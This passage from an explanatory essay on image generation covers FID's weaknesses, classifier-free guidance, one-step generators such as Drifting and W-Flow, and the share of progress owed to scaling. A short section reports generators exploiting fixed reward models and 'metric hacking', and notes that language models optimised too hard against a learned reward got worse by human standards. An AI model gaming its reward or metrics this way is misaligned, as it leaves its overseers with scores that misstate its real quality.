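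Yang and colleagues also asked 17 people to compare sets of nine pictures, and collected 2,929 votes. People preferred the generators with the extra training to the originals, but still chose real photographs over the best generator. Stein and colleagues had criticised this kind of test because a single picture can decide which set a voter chooses, and their own study was much larger. Even so, the preference for real photographs is hard to reconcile with FIDs of 0.77 for the generator and 1.68 for the photographs, since a lower FID is supposed to mean better images.

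The six-network ratio can also reverse FID's rankings. In this evaluation, the one-step generator of Deng and colleagues had a better FID than SiT-XL, an earlier multi-step transformer (1.53 against 2.12), but a worse six-network ratio (10.92 against 8.44). Yang and colleagues warn against treating their ratio as a final answer, since it still uses only means and covariances and depends on which networks they chose.

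### Proposed replacements

Some researchers replace the features, others replace the formula, and CMMD replaces both. According to *M3-Score* (2026), CMMD takes features from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, and uses a distance that doesn't assume the features follow a Gaussian distribution. This distance compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.

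Berthet and colleagues' metric, MIND, keeps Inception's features but drops the Gaussian. It projects the features of both sets onto a random direction, sorts the two resulting lists of numbers, and compares them position by position, then averages the results over up to 1,000 directions. On the one-pixel data, sorting pairs the lower half of the bell curve with black and the upper half with white, so the average squared gap is about 0.40, where FID gives 0. They found that MIND with 5,000 images could replace FID with 50,000. MIND is also harder to fool than FID, though the trick with 4,096 altered copies still lowered it to 31.1% of its original value.

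Chen's alternative reports separately whether the generated images vary too little or too much, which a single distance cannot show.

Researchers have begun to report several metrics together. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports FD-DINOv2 and CMMD as well as FID. It also mentions that one of the generators it tests works in a space built from DINOv2's features, so FD-DINOv2 is not an independent measure of that generator. A similar worry applied to StyleGAN-XL, whose discriminator contained an ImageNet classifier.

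Companies use these metrics too. Chopra and Chopra (2026), in *Pyramid-JiT*, tracked their text-to-image model with FD-DINOv2. They used 25.4, the score of real photographs compared with other real photographs, as a rough lower limit. Their new model scored 27.9, compared with 79.9 for their older latent diffusion model.

### A challenge to the ImageNet standard

Even a perfect distance would only measure how well a model imitates one set of images. Most academic work on diffusion transformers uses ImageNet, where the input is one of 1,000 class labels, while people who use image generators type sentences. In *DiffusionBench*, Leng, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether progress on ImageNet carries over to generating images from text. They trained 21 latent diffusion models, each with about 615 million weights, on both tasks with nearly identical settings. They scored the text-to-image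 versions on three tests of how well pictures match their prompts.

The correlation between ImageNet FID and the three prompt scores ranged from −0.377 to −0.580. A lower FID and a higher prompt score are both better, so perfect agreement would be −1. The agreement was weak to moderate, with FID accounting for 14% to 34% of the variation in the prompt scores. For example, a model built on an encoder called SpatialPE-L had an FID of 1.86 but scored only 0.535 on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear. A model built on the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a worse FID, 2.64, but a better GenEval score, 0.640.

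The correlation would have been higher if Leng and colleagues had included three pixel-space models and the one-step models, which did badly on both tasks. FID ranked the broad families of methods in the same order as the prompt tests, but it was weak at separating good models from slightly better ones, the comparison most papers use it for.

The prompt tests are also imperfect. When Leng and colleagues trained some models for twice as long, the pictures looked better but the scores hardly changed, and one model's GenEval score fell from 0.675 to 0.625. Some of the weak correlation may therefore come from noise in the tests. Leng and colleagues recommend reporting results for both ImageNet and text-to-image generation, and don't claim that ImageNet has become useless. Chopra and Chopra also found that a result didn't carry over between the tasks when they varied the width of the layer that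 compresses each patch. Li and He's FID got worse when they widened this layer beyond 128 numbers, but in Chopra and Chopra's text-to-image model, widths of 256 and 1,024 gave much the same results.

### Guidance

Nearly all these scores depend on a change to sampling that the training loss does not include. In classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022, designers hide the label or prompt from the network in a small share of training examples, often 10%. The network thus learns to denoise with the label $c$ and without it. During sampling, the computer runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

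$$D_w(x,\sigma,c) = D(x,\sigma) + w\,\big[D(x,\sigma,c) - D(x,\sigma)\big].$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction for the label, and larger values push the image further towards it.

Suppose one-pixel images are either black (−1) or white (1). Half of all images are white, but 75% of those labelled "bright" are. For a noisy value of 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$, the best estimate of the original pixel is 0.46 without the label and 0.78 with it. Guidance gives 1.10 with $w = 2$ and 1.74 with $w = 4$. Both values are brighter than white, so a denoiser trained on these pixels should never output them.

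In terms of probabilities, the formula points towards images drawn from

$$p_w(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{w-1}.$$

The bracket is large for images that are much more typical of the label than of images in general. In the example, the share of white rises from 75% in the data to 90% at $w = 2$ and 99% at $w = 4$. A sampler reaches this distribution only roughly, because sharpening a distribution after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it before. A perfect network with $w = 1$ would match the data exactly, and stronger guidance would move its output away from the data.

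Guidance helps real networks a great deal. The table shows the FIDs that Leng and colleagues measured on ImageNet without guidance and with the best guidance strength for each model.

| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder (SD-VAE-EMA) | 10.16 | 2.43 |
| Codes from FLUX.2's autoencoder | 4.53 | 1.37 |
| Codes from DINOv2 | 2.14 | 1.96 |
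| Pixels (JiT) | 21.72 | 4.08 |

Guidance cut the first model's FID by about three-quarters without changing its weights. It also changes rankings, as the DINOv2 model is much better than the FLUX.2 model without guidance but worse with it.

Since FID measures distance from the real images, an improvement in FID suggests that guidance partly corrects the network's mistakes by steering it away from images that don't clearly belong to any class. But when Stein and colleagues compared a diffusion transformer at $w = 1.5$ and $w = 4$, the stronger guidance fooled participants more often while making the pictures within each class less varied and FD-DINOv2 worse. Chen found the same loss of variety at high strengths in two transformers. People can therefore prefer pictures from a distribution that the model was never trained to match.

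### Learning what people prefer

Designers can also train on people's opinions directly. They show people two images made from the same prompt and record which one they choose. A network called a reward model then learns to give each image a score $r$, so that the probability of choosing image A over image B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If image A scores 1 point higher than image B, the model predicts that about 73% of people would choose A. The model is trained as an ordinary classifier, with people's choices as the labels. Leng and colleagues list ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore among such models, and *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports that ImageReward agrees with human rankings better than FID does.

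A designer can use the reward model to fine-tune a generator in two main ways. One is to compute how each pixel affects the reward and trace that effect back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights, much as GAN training does with the discriminator. The other is to generate several pictures for a prompt and make the random choices behind the highest-scoring ones more likely.

To keep the generator from always producing the highest-scoring picture, designers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, $p$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best new distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. For example, if the reward is 1 for white and 0 for black, a generator that starts at 50% white moves to 73% white at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.2$. Guidance has the same mathematical form, with the logarithm of its bracketed term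 as the reward and $w - 1$ in place of $1/\beta$. In both cases, a person chooses one number that sets how much of the data's variety to give up.

A reward model is like a discriminator that has stopped learning. In a GAN, the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest images, so it can learn to reject new kinds of images that fool it. A fixed reward model can't adapt this way, so the generator may move towards images unlike any that people rated, for which the model's scores are unreliable.

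Yang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of exploitation with an automatic score. They trained a generator on metrics based on Inception's features at 100 times their usual learning rate. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID was a respectable 2.09. But the pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the six-network ratio rose to 50.66. They had repeatedly seen similar results in early experiments, which was one reason they wanted a broader metric.

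Prompt tests can have the same problem. Leng and colleagues built a model with 612 million weights on FLUX.1's autoencoder. It scored about 0.55 on GenEval after its main training and 0.90 after further training on a curated set of images. FLUX.2, a commercial model with 32 billion weights, scored 0.854. Leng and colleagues suspected that gains like this one came from "metric hacking" and might not make a model better in general.

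Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human ratings, so they don't measure how badly generators exploit such models. Yang and colleagues cite work on language models in which optimising a learned reward too hard made the outputs worse by human standards. The mathematics doesn't rule out the same outcome for images, and the penalty only limits how far a generator can go.

### Replaced or postponed?

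GANs and diffusion models replaced the goal "produce good images" with "produce images like these examples". The new goal doesn't define what makes an image good. Designers decide that when they choose the training images, the strength of guidance, the people who rate the results, and the metric for selecting the final version.

Choosing the training images is also a judgement of taste. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the statistics of 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o, its pictures took on the same style. The loss was working correctly, and the style came from the chosen images.

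This counts against the strongest version of the reframing claim, that the right objective turned a vague goal into an exact one. But postponing the judgement of quality until a generator worked was still useful, because choosing the better of two pictures is much easier than writing a formula for a good one. Once a generator works, people can compare its outputs and adjust a single number such as $w$.

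## One-step generators: moving the iterations from sampling to training

A GAN makes an image in one pass through its network, while diffusion models usually need many. The transformer DiT-XL takes 250 steps to make a 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet picture. Guidance doubles that to 500 passes of 119 billion operations each, or about 60 trillion operations per picture. Of the multi-step models that Deng and colleagues list for comparison, the one with the fewest steps needs 100 passes.

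Running a denoiser only once on pure noise produces a blurry image. One remedy is distillation, which trains a diffusion model and then trains a second network to produce the first model's finished images in one step. This requires training two models, and the second can reproduce the first's mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have also developed objectives that train a one-step generator directly from images.

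### Shortcuts along a diffusion path

A sampler that adds no noise follows a fixed path from each noise image to one finished image. Consistency models, which Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, learn to map any point on such a path directly to its end. All points on a path share an end, so the network's outputs at neighbouring points should agree.

During training, the computer adds the same noise image to a training image at two slightly different strengths. The network's output for the less noisy version becomes a fixed target for its output on the noisier one. At zero noise, the network's design forces it to return its input unchanged, which ties the chain of targets to real images. For the pixel at 0.5 with $\sigma = 1$, the best denoiser outputs 0.46, but a perfect consistency network outputs 1 because the sampler's path from that point ends at white.

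The method needs no teacher because the training image and the noise give the direction of the path. That direction is wrong for any single image because the real path follows the average over all possible originals. But training averages over those originals, as in denoising, and the remaining error shrinks as the two noise levels get closer. The method's weakness is that errors at low noise become part of the target at higher noise. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a large network trained this way had an FID of 34.24.

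MeanFlow, from Zhengyang Geng and colleagues in 2025, starts from flow matching, where a network predicts the velocity at a single moment. A MeanFlow network instead predicts the average velocity $u$ between time $t$ and an earlier time $r$, closer to the finished image. The distance travelled is $(t-r)\,u$. Its rate of change as $t$ increases is the current velocity $v$, so

$$u + (t-r)\frac{du}{dt} = v, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u = v - (t-r)\frac{du}{dt}.$$

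The right-hand side is the training target. As in flow matching, the difference between a noise image and a training image replaces $v$, and the computer calculates $du/dt$ from the network. Training therefore needs only images and noise.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.8 at time 1, when it is pure noise. The average original is 0, so the flow-matching velocity is 0.8, and one full step at that velocity gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which is grey. The path ends at 1, which is white, so its average velocity is −0.2, and one full step at that velocity gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. MeanFlow, which trains a network to predict the average velocity, reached an FID of 3.43 on ImageNet in a single pass, and an improved version reached 1.72.

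### Drifting models

Both methods take their targets from a diffusion path, but drifting (Deng et al., February 2026) uses no path. Training already takes many thousands of steps, and each one slightly changes the image the generator makes from a given noise input. Drifting specifies what that change should be.

For a generated image $x$, the computer compares $x$ with a batch of real images $y_1, y_2, \dots$ and calculates an attraction:

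$$V^+(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x,y_i)\,(y_i - x)}{\sum_i k(x,y_i)}, \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|/\tau}.$$

The attraction $V^+(x)$ is the average move from $x$ to a real image, with nearby images counting most. The kernel width $\tau$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The repulsion $V^-(x)$ uses the same formula with other generated images in place of real ones. The drift is $V = V^+ - V^-$.

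Suppose a generated pixel is at 0.5, the kernel width is 0.25, and the data are half white (+1) and half black (−1). White is 0.5 away and gets a weight of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. Black is 1.5 away and gets $e^{-6} \approx 0.002$. The weighted average of the two is 0.96, so attraction alone would move the pixel from 0.5 to 0.96.

Repulsion depends on the generator's other pixels. If they are all close to 0.5 too, repulsion is almost zero and the pixel still moves to 0.96. If they are all white, their average is 0.50 above the pixel, so repulsion is 0.50, slightly more than the attraction of 0.46. The pixel then moves down to 0.46, because the generator already makes plenty of white pixels. If the other pixels are half white and half black, like the data, attraction and repulsion are equal and the drift is zero.

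Attraction alone can also make images blurry again. With a kernel width of 1, it moves a white pixel to 0.76, then to 0.64 and 0.57, and eventually to grey. When the generator matches the data, repulsion exactly cancels this attraction.

A training step has five parts:

1. Generate a batch of images of one class from random noise.
2. Draw a batch of real images of that class.
3. Calculate the drift of each generated image.
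4. Add the drift to the image, and treat the result as a fixed target.
5. Change the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the generator's output and the target.

The squared-error loss doesn't cause blur, because each noise input's target is the generator's own output for that input, moved slightly. Guidance happens in the same training step, by adding real images from random classes to the repelling set, which pushes each output towards what is typical of its class. The trained generator still needs only one pass to make an image.

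The attraction and repulsion must cancel when the distributions match. In short training runs with a small generator, the method had an FID of 8.46. Multiplying either the attraction or the repulsion by 1.5 or 2 raised the FID to between 41 and 113, and removing the repulsion raised it to 177. Rescaling the drift in a way that preserved the cancellation gave 8.48. The method also needs many real images at each step. With one per class instead of 64, FID rose to 20.43.

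### Results on ImageNet

The table shows FIDs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, as Deng and colleagues list them.

| Generator | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL (latent diffusion) | 500 | 2.27 |
| Best multi-step model listed | 100 | 1.13 |
| Consistency training | 1 | 34.24 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | 1.72 |
| Drifting, in pixels | 1 | 1.61 |
| Drifting, on an autoencoder's codes | 1 | 1.54 |

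Drifting's pixel version takes 87 billion operations per picture, nearly 700 times fewer than DiT-XL uses over its 500 passes. Its latent version also covered the variety of the real data well, with a recall of 0.62, against 0.57 for DiT-XL and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL.

Moving the iterations into training did not make training use an unusual amount of compute. Drifting uses 920 billion operations per training example, compared with 1,315 billion for improved MeanFlow. With the same total compute, Drifting had an FID of 1.55 and improved MeanFlow 1.72. Drifting's operation count leaves out a separate network that the method depends on. That network took 22 hours to train, compared with 37 hours for the generator on the same hardware.

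### Changing the objective and keeping the network

In May 2026, Han, Li and colleagues replaced the drift with one based on optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*. Their method, W-Flow, computes a transport plan that assigns the generated images in a batch to the real ones so that every real image receives its share. Each generated image moves towards the average of the real images assigned to it. The self-interaction uses a similar plan between two batches of generated images.

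For the generator that outputs white 90% of the time, Drifting with a kernel width of 0.25 moves white pixels towards black by only 0.0006, because black is so far away that it has almost no weight. A transport plan, by contrast, has to move 40% of the probability from white to black whatever the distance, so the average destination of a white pixel is 0.11, a move of 0.89. Once the white pixels differ slightly from one another, the plan can send the darker ones to black and leave the lighter ones at white.

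W-Flow achieved its best FID, 1.29, with a generator that had 679 million weights. The largest Drifting model had 463 million, so it is fairer to compare generators of equal size. An epoch here means one generated image for every image in the training set.

| Generator size | Drifting, 1,280 epochs | W-Flow, 384 epochs | W-Flow, 1,280 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million weights | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.52 |
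| 463 million weights | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

This comes close to a controlled test of objectives. Han and colleagues kept the generator design, data, autoencoder, pretrained encoder and most other settings the same, whereas most comparisons between GANs and diffusion models change several of these at once. The objective also mattered about as much as size, since W-Flow's small generator scored 1.52 and a Drifting generator with 3.5 times as many weights scored 1.54.

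The test is imperfect because W-Flow also changed the form of guidance and used a second generated batch at each step. In a shorter comparison with the same guidance, FID still fell from 8.46 to 7.29. A clear mathematical justification didn't guarantee a better generator, since two other objectives that had one did worse than Drifting in that comparison. The objective based on KL divergence scored 10.17, and the one based on maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance, scored 10.40.

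In October, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (Liang, Huang and Ling, 2026) took the same approach further. Any change to the weights moves all the generated images at once, so a network can learn some sets of moves much more easily than others. The paper's method, TDAC, looks for a transport plan that makes most of the expected progress with the moves that are easiest for the network to learn. With the same generator design and kind of encoder, the 463-million-weight model reached an FID of 1.10, and a larger one reached 1.05.

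Liang and colleagues also timed the older methods and found that a W-Flow step took about a third longer than a Drifting step. W-Flow matched Drifting in 3.3 times fewer epochs, but because its steps were slower, it needed only about 2.5 times less training time.

Changes to the objective and training recipe lowered FID from 1.54 to 1.35 and then to 1.10 in eight months, with no change in the generator's size. This is some of the best evidence that a new objective can bring progress without a larger network. It is less clear how much of the improvement people would notice, because all three scores are below the 1.68 that real validation photographs receive. A multi-step model had already reached 1.13, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) describes a generator that needs only a few steps.

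### What zero drift guarantees

If the generated and real distributions match, the drift is zero. But zero drift does not imply matching distributions in general. Deng and colleagues proved that it does for a bell-curve kernel, but for the kernel they used, they proved it only when both distributions are bell curves. The drift can also be small when the mismatch is large. For example, if a one-pixel generator always outputs white and the kernel width is 0.25, the drift is 0.0007 and the loss is below one millionth, although the generator misses half of the data. In practice, training rescales the drifts in each batch to a standard size, so tiny ones can still have an effect.

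W-Flow's theory is stronger here, because its drift is zero only when the distributions match. Han and colleagues also trained small networks on a set of faces that was 95% elderly people and 5% children. Drifting generated almost no children, while W-Flow still generated them. Drifting's good recall on ImageNet doesn't contradict this, because ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size and training compared images one class at a time.

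As with GANs and diffusion models, matching a finite training set perfectly would mean copying it, but this did not happen in practice. Deng and colleagues measured how similar each generated image was to its nearest training image, on a scale where 1 means identical features. The average was 0.85, lower than the 0.89 for real validation photographs.

Drifting also lacks an ordinary loss to descend. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that for most kernels the drift is not the gradient, or slope, of any function. The cause is the division by the total weight, which varies from place to place. Among kernels that depend only on distance, the bell-curve kernel is the only exception. The squared drift can still be computed, but training doesn't follow its gradient because it treats the targets as fixed.

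This seems to be more a theoretical problem than a practical one. Franz and colleagues changed the division so that the drift became the gradient of a log-ratio between smoothed versions of the generated and real distributions. The results were about as good as before, so the freedom in the original version did not help.

The fixed kernel width is a more serious limit, because a wide kernel smooths out fine detail and a narrow one corrects only local errors. In *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026) studied an ideal version of the method with unlimited data and a perfect network. They proved that with a single bell-curve kernel, the error on the hardest smooth targets can shrink no faster than a power of the logarithm of training time. If the error were proportional to one over the logarithm, halving it would mean squaring the training time, from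 1,000 units to a million. The limit is milder for the kernel that Deng and colleagues used, where it is a power of the training time itself.

Averaging the drift over a continuous range of widths removes the obstacle, and the error then shrinks exponentially, though the proof covers only targets close to a simple reference distribution. On ImageNet, combining three widths lowered FID only slightly, from 8.67 with the best single width to 8.46. The gain may be small because the theory's worst cases are rare in photographs, or because three widths are too few.

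### Borrowed features

The main qualification is that the method needs a useful measure of distance between images. Two photographs of robins can differ in almost every pixel, so in pixel space every real image may be far from every generated one, in which case the kernel gives the drift no useful direction. Deng and colleagues therefore calculated the drift mainly in the feature space of an encoder, a network they had already trained on ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of images. They could not make the method work on ImageNet without such an encoder.

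Much of the improvement came from this choice. They started with a kernel-based objective from 2015, which scored 214.6 in their setting. Calculating the drift from the encoder's features lowered the score to 18.61, and the remaining changes, including their new form of the drift, lowered it to 8.46. Using a larger encoder, training it longer and teaching it to classify ImageNet pictures lowered the same small generator's score to 3.36. The idea of moving samples with a kernel was over a decade old, and it became competitive when researchers added features learned with a different training objective.

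Classification training is a further concern because FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier. When Deng and colleagues left that training out, the FID of their largest latent model rose from 1.54 to 1.72, still level with improved MeanFlow. On FD-DINOv2, which avoids the classifier, Drifting scored 96.5, compared with 122.3 for the best earlier one-step method they list. The classifier therefore does not fully explain the lead, although Drifting used stronger guidance for this score than for its best FID.

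A frozen encoder has the same weakness as a fixed reward model, since the generator could in principle produce flaws that the encoder's features don't capture. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues used features from many scales and locations, as well as the raw data. For robot control, where the data have few dimensions, drifting worked without an encoder.

*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models*, from the autumn of 2026, reduces but does not end this dependence. It uses features learned during training instead of pretrained ones. On CIFAR-10, its FID was 12.81, against 124.94 for standard drifting without an encoder and 28.59 for an older GAN. That is a large improvement, but the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues reached 3.17 on the same data in 2020.

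In November, Unneberg, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea of a path in *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation*. They average the flow-matching velocities over time, so that each point in image space has one fixed direction and the paths never cross. As in a consistency model, the network outputs the end of the path through each point, and it must give the same output for every point on a path. An earlier version of the method had an FID of 17.6. Their version, with guidance built into training and a better recipe, reached 1.6. A text-to-image version scored 0.86 in one pass on GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts. A flow-matching model with 100 steps scored about the same.

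Their training uses no teacher and no loss based on an encoder's features. But the ImageNet and text-to-image models generate codes for an autoencoder built on DINOv2, so they still use pretrained features, in the data representation instead of the loss. Unneberg and colleagues describe training directly on pixels as an open problem.

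## How much of the progress came from scaling

In 2026, new one-step objectives improved image generators without making them larger. But over the longer run generators have grown, from 35.7 million weights in the denoising network that Ho and colleagues trained in 2020 to 32 billion in FLUX.2, almost 900 times as many. Some of the improvement in pictures must have come from scaling alone.

### Measuring a method in units of compute

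To compare scaling with better methods, researchers usually measure both by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 100 hours on a graphics processor to reach some loss and the new method takes 25, the gain is 4. A developer can then get the same model for a quarter of the price, or use the full 100 hours and get what the old method would have delivered in 400, provided the gain is still 4 at that scale.

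Often it isn't. Suppose the old method's error after $C$ units of compute is $C^{-1/4}$ and the new method's is $C^{-1/2}$.

| Compute for the old method | Error | Compute for the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

The new method is the same in every row, but it is worth 25 times more to a developer with a large budget than to one with a small budget. That growth can't be cleanly divided between the method and the compute.

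Compute-equivalent gain can also measure the effect of changing the objective. W-Flow matched Drifting in about 2.5 times less training time, so its gain over Drifting was about 2.5.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling is Rich Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, then progress stalled, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook these programs as computers got cheaper. The lesson is bitter because researchers had usually spent years building in knowledge that turned out not to matter.

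Sutton's examples suggest that, in image generation too, a clever loss will usually improve results less than the next few years of cheaper compute. Lucic and colleagues' finding that tuning budgets explained much of the difference between GAN variants is consistent with this.

Scaling helps only when the training objective is suitable. A network trained with squared error on the one-pixel data will output grey however large it is, and a thousand times more compute only gets it to grey sooner. Exact likelihood with an unrestricted network is a suitable objective, but it takes too much compute. Even if available compute quadrupled every year, computing the normalising constant by direct summation for 32 by 32 colour images would stay out of reach for about 12,000 years.

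I don't think Sutton would object to this reply, and a GAN fits the lesson rather neatly.

A GAN's discriminator replaces a hand-written idea of realism with one learned from examples, which is the kind of change that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends. The disagreement is over whether image generation before 2014 was held back by the lack of a good enough objective or by computers that were too slow for good enough objectives that already existed.

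### Larger GANs and larger denoisers

The clearest evidence on scaling comes from experiments that keep the objective fixed and change the scale. Andrew Brock and colleagues did this for GANs in 2018 with BigGAN, using 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images. Their baseline had an FID of 18.65. Using eight times as many images in each training step lowered it to 12.39, and then making the network 50% wider, which roughly doubled the number of weights, lowered it to 9.54.

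The larger GANs were also hard to train reliably. BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, so the researchers used copies of the network saved before the collapse. In 2023 Minguk Kang and colleagues found that simply enlarging StyleGAN made training unstable, and they had to redesign the network to build GigaGAN, which has a billion weights.

Denoising scaled more smoothly. William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the diffusion transformer, DiT, in 2022 and trained it in several sizes with the same loss. These are the results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels after 400,000 training steps, without guidance.

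| Size | Weights | Operations per pass | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 33 million | 6 billion | 68.4 |
| Base | 130 million | 23 billion | 43.5 |
| Large | 458 million | 81 billion | 23.3 |
| Extra large | 675 million | 119 billion | 19.5 |

"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" (Peebles and Xie, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.93 between operations per forward pass and FID, where lower is better, across the twelve models it tested. Extra compute during sampling could not make up for a smaller network. The large model with 1,000 sampling steps used about five times as much compute per image as the extra-large model with 128 steps, but had a worse FID.

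Even here, training length and guidance mattered as well as size. Training the extra-large model for 7 million steps lowered its FID to 9.62, and guidance, which is not a form of scaling, then lowered it to 2.27.

In 2024 Zhengyang Liang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers with between $10^{17}$ and $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations and found that the loss followed a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by a similar proportion. From these runs they accurately predicted the loss of a text-to-image model with a billion weights trained with $10^{21}$ operations. FID followed the same trend as the loss.

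Wen (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, trained generators that receive a question as a picture of text, with no separate text input, and have to draw the answer. Their performance on these reasoning tasks also improved predictably with scale, following a power law.

This predictability counts in favor of the denoising objective as much as scaling. Developers can justify paying for ten times more compute if they know how much it will improve the model, but not if their GAN may collapse halfway through training. Near the top of the ImageNet rankings, however, scaling brings only small gains. Doubling JiT, Li and He's pixel transformer, from about 1 billion to 2 billion weights lowered its FID only from 1.86 to 1.82. At scores this close to those of real photographs, FID may no longer reflect improvements in the images.

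### What training costs now

Training a good text-to-image model no longer takes a large company's budget. *Training a Text-to-Image Model for $21K* (Chopra and Chopra, 2026) describes a model with 2 billion weights that Linum trained on 660 million samples for $21,000. In 2022, Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, put the market price of training the first Stable Diffusion, which had fewer than half as many weights, at about $600,000. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, and chips have also improved, but the price has clearly dropped a lot.

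Linum's founders credit the design of their new network, Pyramid-JiT, for its gains over their earlier latent diffusion model, Linum v2. Pyramid-JiT works directly on pixels and needs a context a quarter as long, so it makes about a sixteenth as many comparisons between tokens. It also predicts the picture at several resolutions within the network, starting with a rough draft and then adding detail. Chopra and Chopra report that it matched Linum v2's FD-DINOv2 after 11.3 times fewer training samples, and that it trained in 4.3 times fewer GPU-hours while producing four times as many pixels.

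These changes to the network and the data representation gave a gain equivalent to using at least 4.3 times as much compute, compared with about 2.5 times for W-Flow's change of objective. The figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the two kinds of change, but they suggest that a new objective doesn't obviously help more than a good redesign of the network. The extra low-resolution predictions are a borderline case because they add terms to the loss, although the network is still learning to denoise.

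Savings like these mostly go towards more scaling. Linum calls its model a stepping stone towards larger video models, and video takes especially large amounts of compute. In Linum's older design, a five-second clip at 720p took 110,000 tokens.

It is hard to separate the contributions of compute and method across the whole history of image generation. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee (2026) credits recent progress to several interacting factors, including transformers that scale well, better captions and better text encoders, but doesn't give each a share. Progress in image classification is easier to divide because researchers can compare the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The usual training loss for classifiers hardly changed in those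 years, so little of that gain can have come from reframing. A similar study of image generators would have to retrain old methods until they reached a fixed quality, and FID is an unreliable measure of quality.

### Old objectives on new networks

Since 2024, several of the objectives that GANs and diffusion models displaced have caught up, which suggests that the choice of objective was not the bottleneck.

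Normalising flows are the most surprising case. In 2016, Real NVP scored 3.98 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. In December 2024, Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues at Apple published TarFlow, which builds the reversible steps out of transformers. It trains on exact likelihood, as Real NVP did, and reached 2.99 bits per dimension, the best result up to then, with pictures comparable to those of diffusion models. In 2025, STARFlow, which works on an autoencoder's codes, reached an FID of 2.40 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 2.27 for DiT-XL.

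Autoregressive prediction came back in the same year. Peize Sun and colleagues trained a model with the design of Llama, a language model, to predict image codes one after another, in the left-to-right order that van den Oord and colleagues had used for pixels. Their largest model, LlamaGen, has 3.1 billion weights and reached an FID of 2.18. VAR, a model by Keyu Tian and colleagues, instead predicts a coarse version of the whole picture first and then finer and finer versions. It reached an FID of 1.73, and its results followed a power law in model size, much as language models' do.

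GANs had their own revival with R3GAN, where most of the measured improvement came from the modern network.

These results weaken the view that framing was the bottleneck. The training objective of a normalising flow is the same in 2025 as it was in 2014, and the idea of predicting each pixel from earlier ones is decades older than GANs. The networks, the compute and the data representation changed. Judging these methods only by their images from 2016 would have put too much blame on the objectives.

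That is only partly true, though, because the revived methods borrowed a good deal from their rivals. TarFlow trains on images with added noise and removes the noise after sampling, an idea from diffusion, and it also uses guidance. LlamaGen and VAR predict codes from an autoencoder whose training included a discriminator. MAR, a 2024 model by Tianhong Li and colleagues, is autoregressive overall but trains with a small denoising loss for each token, and it reached an FID of 1.55. It is hard to say which objective deserves the credit for a model like that.

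The older objectives also needed more resources to reach the same quality. LlamaGen has about 4.6 times as many weights as DiT-XL for roughly the same FID, and it arrived a year and a half later. The choice of objective therefore seems to have reduced the resources needed by a factor of a few and saved a few years, which is much less than making an impossible problem possible.

### Language models kept one objective

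Researchers have done much more work to measure how much scaling contributed to progress in language models, whose main training objective has stayed the same for decades. The network reads some text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and it is trained with the same loss as an image classifier.

In 2024 Anson Ho (not the Ho of the diffusion paper) and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Compute grew by a factor of about 10 million over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, scaling up compute therefore accounted for roughly 60% of the combined growth and better methods for roughly 40%. Parker Whitfill has argued that the estimate for methods may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute.

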